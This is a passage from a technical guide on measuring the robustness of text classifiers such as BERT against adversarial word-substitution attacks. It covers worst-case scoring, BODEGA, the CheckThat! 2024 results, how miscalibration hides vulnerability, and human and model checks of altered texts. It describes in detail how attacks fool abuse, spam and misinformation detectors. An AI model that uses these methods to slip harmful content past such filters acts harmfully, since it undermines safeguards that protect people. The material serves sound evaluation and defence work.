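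To compute a worst-case score, the tester counts a text as surviving only if every attack fails on it. The BERT classifier had a clean accuracy of 91.8%, so its accuracy under TextFooler alone was about 0.918 × 0.193, or 17.7%. Its worst-case accuracy across all four attacks was about 0.918 × 0.039, or 3.6%. A developer who ran only TextFooler, the strongest of the four, would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy under attack about fivefold.

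The attacks complement one another because different texts are vulnerable to each. Raina and Gales ranked texts by how small a change each attack needed to fool the classifier. For BERT on film reviews, the correlation between the rankings for TextFooler and BAE was only 0.06, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. They attribute this to the attacks' different rules about which changes to try. A word with no usable replacement in one attack may have several in the other.

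Different rules also make the combined score harder to interpret. In one of Asthana and colleagues' examples, BAE changed a review so that a critic who was "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" became "satisfied". If one attack in the set allows changes like this, its false successes count towards the worst-case score alongside the other attacks' real ones, making the score less trustworthy. The tester should therefore leave out any attack whose changes would not be acceptable in the situation being tested, and publish each attack's results alongside the combined score.

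### Comparing attacks under equal constraints

Equal constraints matter even more when the aim is to find the better attack. Morris and colleagues' comparison, which found the genetic algorithm more successful than TextFooler's greedy search, shows how much they matter. They ran both searches on 1,000 film-review samples against the same BERT model, first with TextFooler's own constraints and then with much stricter ones. The stricter constraints required a word similarity of at least 0.9 instead of 0.5 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error.

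| Constraints | Search | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Loose | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Switching the search method changed the score by only 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points, while switching the constraints changed it by more than 80. Anyone who compared the greedy search under loose constraints (91.1%) with the genetic search under strict constraints (12.0%) would have wrongly concluded that the greedy search was more thorough.

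A single constraint can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of search method does. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word-similarity rule from the strict attack, its success rate on film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence-similarity rule instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

Under the strict constraints, the genetic algorithm gained only 1.4 percentage points over the greedy search, or at most 14 of the 1,000 samples, and used more than 160 times as many queries. If the averages include failed attempts, the greedy search needed about 256 queries per success and the genetic algorithm about 37,000. With tighter constraints, the greedy search used fewer queries, probably because the constraints rejected most substitutes before they reached the model. The genetic algorithm used more, probably because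 it went through more rounds without finding a success.

The genetic algorithm is the better search for measuring how many adversarial examples exist, but the greedy search would almost certainly find more of them with a budget of a few hundred queries.

### One name, two attacks

As with DeepWordBug, attacks with the same name may not test a classifier under the same conditions. Asthana and colleagues used TextBugger from both libraries. They describe TextAttack's version as a black-box attack that alters characters, and OpenAttack's as a white-box attack that alters characters and whole words. On IMDB reviews, TextAttack's version succeeded 57% of the time and OpenAttack's 79%.

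The results on other data don't support attributing the 22-point difference to access to the model's internals. TextAttack's version did better on the shorter film-review texts of SST-2 (68% against 65%) and on tweets from the Hatebase collection (56% against 54%). All four OpenAttack attacks in the study also changed a larger share of words than any of the TextAttack attacks.

The two versions may not have attacked the same reviews. TextAttack's TextBugger produced about 8,000 successes on IMDB, and OpenAttack's produced about 33,100. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly 14,000 and 42,000 attempts, respectively. The target models and the source collection were the same, but a different selection of reviews could account for some of the gap in success rates. A report therefore needs to state the level of access, the kinds of edits allowed and the number of texts attempted, as well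 as the library and its version.

### Scores that combine success with similarity

The usual approach sets a limit on how much a text may change, then counts successes within that limit. Przybyła and colleagues object that nobody knows where to put the limit, particularly for misinformation. How many words can an attacker swap in a genuine news report before it stops being credible? BODEGA reverses the approach. It requires the label to change and then measures how similar the altered text is to the original. For an original text *x* and an altered text *x*′,

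BODEGA score(*x*, *x*′) = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label has changed and 0 if it hasn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how closely the meanings of two sentences match, on a scale from 0 to 1. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs up the sentences and averages their scores. Character similarity is

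1 − *d*(*x*, *x*′) / max(|*x*|, |*x*′|),

where |*x*| is the number of characters in *x* and *d* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

Changing "perfect performance by the actor" to "spotless performance by the actor" takes six character edits. The longer sentence has 33 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/33, or 0.82. If the classifier no longer labels the review positive and BLEURT gives the pair a hypothetical 0.80, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.66. If the classifier still labels the review positive, the score is 0. A test's score is the average over all the texts, including the zeros.

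Multiplying by similarity penalises attacks that succeed by replacing the text with something else. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* reports that SCPN, an existing attack, changed BERT's label on 92% of news articles in a test for political bias. Its BODEGA score was 0.00 because its output had almost nothing in common with the articles.

A single score can also hide important differences. On a test for detecting rumours, DeepWordBug and TextFooler both scored 0.16 against BERT. DeepWordBug changed the label on 23% of texts, with a semantic similarity of 0.70, while TextFooler changed it on 41%, with a similarity of 0.43. An operator worried about the volume of rumours getting through would care more about TextFooler, provided that readers could still understand its output. For most purposes, researchers should interpret the three component scores separately, an option noted in *Attacking Misinformation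 Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which also uses BODEGA.

### The CheckThat! competition

The 2024 CheckThat! task used BODEGA scores to rank its six teams. Each team attacked three classifiers on each of five kinds of data: politically biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and misinformation about COVID-19. The classifiers were an LSTM, a BERT model and a RoBERTa model that the organisers revealed only a week before the deadline. OpenFact won with an average of 0.75. For comparison, BERT-ATTACK, an existing attack that replaces words with a language model's suggestions, averaged 0.43.

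The organisers also had people judge whether 100 successful examples from each team kept the original meaning. All the examples came from attacks on the RoBERTa classifier using the fact-checking data. Ranking the teams by the share of examples that kept the meaning almost reversed their order. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often an attack both changed the label and kept the meaning.

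| Team | Average BODEGA score, all tests | Label changed, fact-checking | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

On these data, the fifth-placed team scores slightly higher than TurQUaz, and the winner is second to last. OpenFact's semantic similarity in the same test was 0.82, which would seem high to anyone who had not read the texts. One of its examples changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack", which reverses the claim but leaves most of the sentence unchanged. SINAI and MMU_NLP did better with readers by using look-alike characters, which leave the wording intact, though MMU_NLP also replaced some words.

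Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking is an unusually severe test of meaning, since changing one date can make a true claim false. The reversal might be smaller for biased news, where an article's overall style matters more than individual words. But a team that aims for a high BODEGA score has a reason to make small changes that reverse the meaning, because these often change the label and BLEURT does not penalise them enough. The score is much more useful for discarding hopeless attacks than for choosing between the best ones.

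### When a model only looks robust

The target model, like the attack and the measure, can make a result misleading. This happens when it returns confidence scores that the attack can't use to guide its search. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made a classifier appear about three times as robust without changing any of its answers.

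A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion can include a number called the temperature, *T*. With *l*ᵢ as the logit for label *i*, the probability of label *c* is

*p*(*c*) = exp(*l*_c / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*l*ᵢ / *T*).

The standard temperature is 1. Lowering it pushes the largest probability towards 1 and the others towards 0. This makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change its predictions, because the label with the largest logit still has the highest probability.

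This can defeat a search like TextFooler's. Suppose a review has a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and swapping one word lowers the first logit to 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the confidence in "positive" drops from 88% to 86%, so the attack can detect the progress and build on it. At a temperature of 0.1, the confidence before and after the swap is so close to 1 that a computer using single precision stores both values as exactly 1. The attack then can't distinguish the useful swap from a useless one, so it has to choose without guidance and may miss a combination of words that would fool the classifier.

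Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on film reviews. Lowering the temperature raised its average confidence only from 97.08% to 99.98% and left its clean accuracy at 88.96%. The table shows its accuracy under four attacks from TextAttack.

| Attack | Original model | Overconfident version | Overconfident version, attacked after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
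| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

To get the last column, the team used a set of labelled texts to choose the temperature that made the correct labels most probable overall. This is a standard way to calibrate a model so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. They ran the attacks on the recalibrated copy, then gave the resulting texts to the overconfident version. Almost all of the apparent robustness disappeared. Adversarial examples for the overconfident model had existed all along, and the attacks found them once they had usable scores to guide the search.

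Extreme underconfidence can have a similar effect, and standard calibration may not remove it. A version of the model that rated every answer close to 50% had an accuracy of 32.18% under DeepWordBug, and calibration reduced this only to 31.52%. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which the attack lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy fell to 21.98%. This search is slower because it runs an attack at each temperature. They recommend at least the simple calibration in every robustness test, which takes little effort when the tester has access to the logits.

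### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers can produce this illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues examined DDi-AT, a training method meant to make classifiers more robust. It appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 56.54%, but after recalibration the figure was 18.36%. They traced the effect to a step that rescales the gradients during training and makes the model overconfident. Adding only that step to ordinary training produced an accuracy of 47.22%, which fell to 18.79% after recalibration.

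A tester who runs only a library's default attacks would have declared DDi-AT a success. The defaults suit ordinary classifiers, and a defence may interfere with something they rely on. The tester therefore has to find out how the defence works and change the attack to match. For example, if a spellchecker cleans up each text before classification, the attack should query the spellchecker and classifier as one system. It should also try misspellings that the spellchecker changes to the wrong word, since those it repairs properly test only the spellchecker.

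A quick check is to test the defended model on adversarial examples made for an undefended version of it. If these fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack's search is probably failing. When Raina and colleagues tried this on DDi-AT, the transferred examples lowered its accuracy, but not by as much as attacking it after recalibration. A defence can pass this check without making the model more robust.

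The third classifier in the CheckThat! competition was a RoBERTa model trained on examples from BERT-ATTACK. On propaganda sentences, BERT-ATTACK changed the classifier's label only 32% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary BERT model, though some of that difference may come from using RoBERTa instead of BERT. OpenFact, which combined and modified several attacks, still changed the label on 93% of the sentences, and TextTrojaners on 97%. On fact-checking, the training gave no visible protection even against BERT-ATTACK, which succeeded 79% of the time against this classifier and 77% against BERT.

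Some attacks did need more queries against this classifier. TextTrojaners needed an average of 10,287 per propaganda sentence, compared with 4,097 against BERT. An attacker with a copy of the model would just need more computing time to make the extra queries. But if a website limits submissions, even 4,097 queries would be too many, and the tester would have to rerun the attack with a realistic query limit to find out whether the training had helped.

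## Checking that an altered text still means the same

Every changed label counts toward an attack's success rate as a mistake by the classifier, but some of those changes are correct, as when an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A success rate of 85% could therefore mean that the classifier fails on most reviews, or that it correctly follows changes in meaning that the attack should not have made. Someone has to read the altered texts to find out which.

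### Four constraints and how attacks break them

The table shows how an altered text can break each of the four kinds of constraint that Morris and colleagues distinguish. The examples for meaning, grammar and suspicion are real TextFooler outputs that passed its own automatic checks.

| Constraint broken | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" |
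| Grammar | "A grating, emaciated flick" | "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Overlap | "The cat sat on the mat" | "The mat was where the cat sat" |
| Suspicion | "Great character interaction" | "Gargantuan character interaction" |

Software can measure overlap exactly by counting character edits, and a grammar checker can find many errors using fixed rules. Whether an altered text keeps its meaning or looks suspicious depends on the reader, so researchers need to test any automatic check for either against people's judgments.

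### Where readers draw the line

Morris and colleagues ran such a test on TextFooler and the genetic attack. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them each original beside its altered version with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 (agree), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

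The wording of the statement matters because people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when one contradicts the other. Earlier studies had often asked how similar two texts were. The required score of 4 is a rule of thumb, and the workers often disagreed. On an average pair, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

The team checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source checker. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates"), which appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions across 3,115 pairs.

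To test whether altered sentences looked suspicious, workers read film-review sentences one at a time, half of them altered by TextFooler, and judged whether each was real or altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of the altered sentences but wrongly marked 19% of the real ones as altered.

Morris and colleagues then looked for settings that readers would accept. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum similarity between words at 0.9. Keeping that limit, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 from each. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98. This threshold is specific to the BERT-based sentence encoder they used, so a tester with a different encoder would need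 to repeat the survey. The adjusted attack in the next table is TextFooler with these limits and a ban on new grammatical errors. The search comparison used the same strict constraints.

| | Film-review sentences | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 |
| Meaning rating, adjusted | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Success rate, original TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
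| Success rate, adjusted | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted, without the word limit | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Adjusted, without the sentence limit | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |

The 86.6% for film-review sentences matches the original TextFooler paper. Morris and colleagues' own run, which they used to compare search methods, gave 91.1%.

The limit on word similarity mattered most on the longer reviews too. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even with the sentence limit and the grammar check. This is probably because changing one word in a 200-word review barely affects a similarity score for the surrounding text.

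The adjusted attack still finds real failures. When it changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films", BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. But its low success rate understates how often the classifier can fail, because strict limits also reject acceptable changes. The original TextFooler fooled the classifier by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably take as the same lukewarm recommendation. The adjusted attack found no change it could use on that review. The share of film-review sentences that a synonym attack can validly flip is therefore probably well above 10.6% and well below 86.6%.

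### Nine attacks and 378 readers

A larger survey asked more directly whether people would still give an altered text its original label. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-level attacks from TextAttack against sentiment classifiers trained on reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes. From 25,283 successful attacks, they sampled about 3,000 texts of up to 50 words and showed them to 378 adults recruited through universities, LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for paid research participants.

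Each participant first read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five original, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled each one positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They later compared four other altered texts with their originals. The first part resembles reading on a website, where people have no original to compare with the text.

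People gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected a computer had changed 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Those figures are close to the 57% and 19% in Morris and colleagues' smaller study.

| Attack | Expected label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
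| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |

The three attacks that fill gaps with a language model's suggestions, BAE, CLARE and BERT-ATTACK, all rank in the lower half for preserving the original label. A language model can fill the gap in "the acting is ___" with an insult as easily as a compliment. TextFooler may have done better because its word vectors keep opposites apart. BAE's output raised less suspicion than most, so a text can read naturally and still be useless for testing the classifier because its meaning has changed.

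TextFooler's 85.9% does not differ significantly from the result for unaltered texts, although Morris and colleagues' workers were on average unsure whether its changes preserved meaning. Both results can hold because a text can lose its original meaning and still keep its label. "Gargantuan character interaction" no longer makes the original point, but a reader forced to choose would probably still call it praise. Keeping the label is enough for testing a sentiment classifier, but a text used to test a fact-checking system must still make the same claim.

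Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that people and grammar checkers disagree. LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people comparing them with the originals saw new errors in 40.6%. The paper also reports that people suspected 73% of the texts they thought were free of errors and only 44.6% of those they thought had some, which looks doubtful. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, and mixing up "yes" and "no" in the analysis would explain this result.

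The survey covered only short English reviews. It also sampled texts evenly across levels of editing, up to 40% of the words, so an ordinary attack run could produce a different mix of lightly and heavily edited texts. Heavier editing made people more suspicious but had no detectable effect on whether they gave the expected label.

### Correcting the success rate

In the invented test with 1,000 texts, the attack flipped 782 of the 920 correct labels, a success rate of 85%. Suppose people read a sample of those flips and give the original's label to half of them. If *v* is the share they confirm, then

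valid success rate = *S* × *v* / *C* = 782 × 0.5 / 920 = 42.5%.

Accuracy under attack rises from 13.8% to 52.9% because the other 391 flips no longer count as errors. It is realistic to assume that half of attacked film reviews keep their labels, since Asthana and colleagues found that 51% of the attacked sentiment texts they checked did, compared with 81% of the abusive texts.

The calculation assumes that the tester picked the sample at random from all the flips. It also treats each invalid flip as a failed attack. But TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. If a reader had rejected that version, the search could have continued and might have found a valid one, so 42.5% probably underestimates the success rate of an attacker who checks the output.

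Readers make mistakes as well. Let *a* be the share of valid texts to which readers give the original label, and *e* the share of invalid texts to which they give it in error. The true share of valid flips is then

*r* = (*v* − *e*) / (*a* − *e*).

Participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the expected label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts, which suggests *a* = 0.888. If they made errors at the same rate on invalid texts, *e* would be 0.112. Their 71.9% for altered texts would then correspond to a true share of valid texts of (0.719 − 0.112) / (0.888 − 0.112), or about 78%. The same correction would leave a result of 50% unchanged.

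With two labels, readers who guessed would also score 50%. A figure like BAE's 55.4% could mean that nearly half of the texts now fit the other label, or that many were too garbled for readers to tell which label fits. To separate these cases, the tester can give each text to several readers and let them answer "unclear". A text that most readers find unclear should count as invalid, since it has no label for the classifier to get wrong.

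The sample size limits how precise the corrected score can be. If readers confirm 50 of 100 flips, the 95% margin of error on *v* is about 10 percentage points, so the valid success rate could be between 34% and 51%. If they confirm 10 of 20, the range is 24% to 61%. Having more readers per text makes each verdict more reliable but does not make up for having too few texts. With 100 examples per team, MMU_NLP's lead over TurQUaz in the CheckThat! competition (65% against 62%) could easily be due to chance.

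Correction can also change the comparison between attacks. In Raina and Gales's test on film reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT on 80.7% of texts and BAE on 63.9%. Multiplying these by the label rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured gives about 69% and 35%, which doubles the gap. The two studies used different models and texts, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the raw score overstates BAE's success much more than TextFooler's.

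### Does the text have to look untouched?

Researchers who design attacks often require that the altered text keep its original label and that nobody notice the changes. The second requirement came from work on images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences had studied attacks under rules that no real attacker follows.

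Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted would have to make a change that people cannot detect even when comparing it with the original. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has more room, because viewers will accept a cropped picture as long as they can follow the fight. Another attacker may need something that looks genuine but doesn't have to match a particular original. A spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need undetectable changes and found no compelling case. They accepted that a subtler attack may be easier to deny or may go unnoticed for longer.

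Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* Someone posting abuse wants it to get past the filter and still hurt the reader. The paper therefore treats fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries as the main goals, and small edits and fluent writing as secondary.

Their own survey supports this order. Three annotators scored altered texts from 0 to 2 for how well the harmful meaning survived, using 100 pairs for each attack in each of two tasks. On abusive posts, BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler, which are meant to be subtle, averaged 0.35 and 0.87. The lighter of two versions of DeepWordBug, whose misspellings anyone can see, averaged 1.45. BERT-ATTACK had changed the label on 57% of posts in one of the abuse datasets, but with a score that low, most of those posts probably no longer carried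 the abuse.

However, the ranking depends on the reader. Chen and colleagues note that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, add forged reviews and phishing emails, which fail if the reader notices something is off. Both groups accept that the altered text must still convey the attacker's message. They disagree about how many attackers also need the reader's trust, which a tester can determine for one system at a time.

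| Constraint | Test of a spam filter | Test of a forged-review detector |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The offer and the way to respond survive | The review still recommends the same product about as strongly |
| Grammar | Recipients can read it | No more errors than genuine reviews contain |
| Overlap | No limit | No limit |
| Suspicion | Loose for advertising, strict for messages that impersonate someone | Readers doubt it no more often than they doubt genuine reviews |

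Neither attacker has to stay close to a particular original, so a limit on character edits would make both tests unrealistically easy for the classifier. The spammer can also send many different advertisements, so the success rate per message understates the threat. If a strict attack works on only one advertisement in ten, a spammer with ten different advertisements has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the outcomes are independent. A realistic test would therefore start from many wordings of the same offer.

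Whether a review is forged depends on who wrote it and why, so rewording cannot make a forged review genuine, and asking readers for the correct label would be pointless. The tester should instead mix altered reviews with genuine ones and ask readers what each one says about the product and whether it seems authentic.

How testers ask about authenticity affects the answers they get. Tonni and colleagues collected more than 3,000 judgements of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42, so readers leaned towards "human" on average even for the altered texts. They gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals, a much smaller gap than in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where people had to choose one of two answers.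 Testers can therefore learn little from a suspicion score unless readers also judge genuine texts under the same question.

Automatic similarity scores cannot replace the readers' ratings, because a text can stay very close to its original and still look strange. Tonni and colleagues compared eleven such scores with the ratings, and the strongest correlation, for BLEURT, was only −0.14.

### Language models as judges of meaning

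Reading hundreds of altered texts is slow, so recent attack papers have used language models for part of the work. *Q-FAKER* (2025) combined an evaluation by ChatGPT with ratings from four people, who judged each text's label, meaning and naturalness. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether attacks on BERT had succeeded only by changing the meaning. On its measure of preserved meaning, the existing attack HQA-Attack scored from 62% to 93%, depending on the dataset. If GPT-4o's judgments are right, that range is wide enough to change a corrected success rate considerably.

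Evidence from a related task suggests that a language model may be able to check whether an altered text keeps its meaning. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) studied whether language models can predict the edits users will ask for. As part of that study, a model judged whether two requests would lead to the same edit, and it agreed with a person on 93 of 100 pairs (95% interval 86% to 97%). But nobody had altered those requests to fool a classifier. Adversarial examples are texts that one language model has already misclassified, and a judge with similar weaknesses might get them wrong too.

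*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) dealt with an earlier form of this problem. When an attack must both fool a classifier and pass a similarity model's check, some of its successes may have fooled the similarity model too. A search that tries hundreds of versions is good at finding such errors. A tester who uses a language model as a constraint during the search should therefore have a different model, or people, check the results.

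Tonni and colleagues compared model and human ratings more directly, though they measured suspicion rather than meaning. They asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to rate altered texts on the same scale their human readers used. GPT-4 was better at detecting alteration than at predicting how suspicious people would be. Current models are far more capable, but a model that spots changes better would not necessarily rate texts more like ordinary readers do.

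Simple agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If 81% of altered texts keep their labels, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 81% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how well models grade answers, therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the chance agreement. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0. In *Judge's Verdict*, people averaged 0.801, which gives a model a human standard to meet. The judge in *Edit Recommendation* reached 0.86 on its own task.

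A tester can measure the judge's errors by having people label a random sample of flips, then correct its verdicts with the formula used for readers. Suppose a model judge approves 60% of the 782 flips. On the sample, it approves 95% of the texts people consider valid and 20% of those they consider invalid. The estimated share of valid flips is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 53%, which gives a valid success rate of 45%, compared with 51% from the uncorrected verdicts.

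People can review the pairs on which the judge's votes are split. The judge in *Edit Recommendation* voted three times on each pair. It agreed with the human annotator on 95% of the pairs where its votes were unanimous, but on only two of the four where they were split.

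## Building and reusing datasets of attacked texts

Running attacks takes computing time, and checking the results takes people's time. A published dataset of attacked texts saves other researchers from repeating that work. Its makers can spend their budget on producing more texts or on checking them, and two teams that built datasets in the early 2020s made opposite choices.

For TCAB, Asthana and colleagues kept every altered text that fooled its target model, about 1.5 million in all, and had people check a small sample. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, filtered their attacks so strictly that the resulting dataset, AdvGLUE, has only 4,978 test items. AdvGLUE is for measuring robustness, so every wrong label distorts the scores. TCAB is mainly for training software to recognise attacks, which takes many examples, and these can include attacks that spoil a text's meaning.

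### How TCAB was made

Asthana and colleagues started with six collections of English text, three with sentiment labels and three with abuse labels. They trained classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on each collection, which gave them 18 target models. They then ran twelve attacks, eight from TextAttack and four from OpenAttack, on test-set texts that the target model had classified correctly, with a limit of 500 queries per text. The twelve include both libraries' versions of TextBugger, so they represent eleven methods.

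Some parts of TCAB are small because it leaves out the harmless comments in the abuse collections, which few attackers would want blocked. For example, fewer than 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, so most of that collection was left out.

The work ran from November 2020 to November 2021 and produced 1,504,607 successful attacks. TCAB also includes 909,987 unaltered texts for comparison. The counts in the table are sums over the twelve attacks and come to slightly more than the published total, so they are approximate.

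| Source texts | Task | Average length | Successful attacks | Label kept, according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change tweets | Sentiment | 17 words | 563,000 | 48% |
| IMDB film reviews | Sentiment | 231 words | 152,000 | 52% |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | Sentiment | 19 words | 456,000 | 51% |
| Wikipedia discussion pages | Abuse | 68 words | 45,000 | 81% |
| Hatebase tweets | Abuse | 14 words | 37,000 | 81% |
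| Civil Comments (news sites) | Abuse | 51 words | 287,000 | 81% |

Texts that are easy to attack are overrepresented in TCAB. On Civil Comments, all twelve attacks often succeeded against the same comment, while rarely more than three succeeded against the same IMDB review. A random sample from TCAB will therefore contain many versions of the comments that were easiest to attack.

### The human check on TCAB

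For the last column of the table, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 5,581 of the attacked texts from 1 to 5 for how positive or how toxic they were, with five workers per text. A text kept its label if the median rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label. For neutral tweets, the median had to be exactly 3. The abusive texts probably kept their labels more often because an abusive comment often contains several insults and stays abusive when an attack changes one, whereas the sentiment of a short review can depend on a single word.

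Across all the texts the workers rated, 67.6% kept their labels. That figure is too high for TCAB as a whole, because sentiment texts make up about three quarters of the collection but only roughly half of the sample. Weighting each source by its size gives about 57%.

The check cost roughly $3,200, or 57 cents per text. At that rate, checking all of TCAB would have cost more than $850,000. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that a version containing only verified attacks would be useful but much more expensive to make.

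The sentiment results may also understate how often attacked texts keep their labels. DeepWordBug only misspells words, which seldom turns praise into criticism, yet just 58% of its SST-2 examples kept their labels in TCAB. For TextFooler, the figure was 43% in TCAB but 86% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Readers in that survey had to choose between positive and negative, whereas TCAB counted a neutral median rating of 3 as a lost label. The TCAB workers also rated only attacked texts, so nobody knows how many unaltered reviews would have failed the same test.

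BAE did worst on SST-2, with 31%. The check covered only about 90 texts for each pair of attack and source, so the margin of error is around 10 percentage points. Even so, most of BAE's SST-2 examples probably no longer deserve the label TCAB lists for them. A classifier that always agreed with human readers would score poorly on those texts. Anyone using TCAB to measure robustness should leave them out or have people relabel them.

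### How AdvGLUE filters its attacks

AdvGLUE builds on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. In SST-2, a model classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The other four tasks use pairs of texts. The model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

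Wang and colleagues used 14 methods. Five, including TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK, change words. Five others change whole sentences or add distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other four supply test items that people wrote or produced from templates.

The automatic attacks needed models to attack. The team used a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a group of RoBERTa models that answer jointly. An altered text then had to pass three filters:

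1. It had to fool all three models, including the two it was not made for.
2. If the attack had changed individual words, it could have changed at most 15% of them. For attacks on whole sentences, the team kept the versions that an automatic measure rated most similar to the originals.
3. Five people labelled it. At least four had to agree, and their answer had to match the original label.

"Spotless performance by the actor" would fail the second filter because it changes one word in five. Workers had to label at least 17 of 20 practice texts correctly to qualify as annotators. Of the 100 who tried each task, 70 qualified for film reviews but only 33 for MNLI.

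The filtering removed most of the attacks' apparent success. On SST-2, the eight automatic attacks that were filtered had fooled the three models on an average of 63.5% of the texts the models had classified correctly. Counting only the altered texts that passed every filter, the average fell to 6.5%, and TextFooler's rate fell from 95% to 9%. These low figures understate what a determined attacker could do, as does any success rate corrected after the attack has stopped.

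About a third of the test set skipped this process. This third consists of 1,013 items with added distractions and 747 that people wrote or produced from templates. Wang and colleagues regarded all 1,760 as valid by design or already checked.

### Are 90% of attacks invalid?

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the examples from automatic attacks either change the meaning or mislead people as well as models. The 90% is the share that the filters removed. On SST-2, it follows directly from the two success rates:

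1 − 6.5 / 63.5 ≈ 90%.

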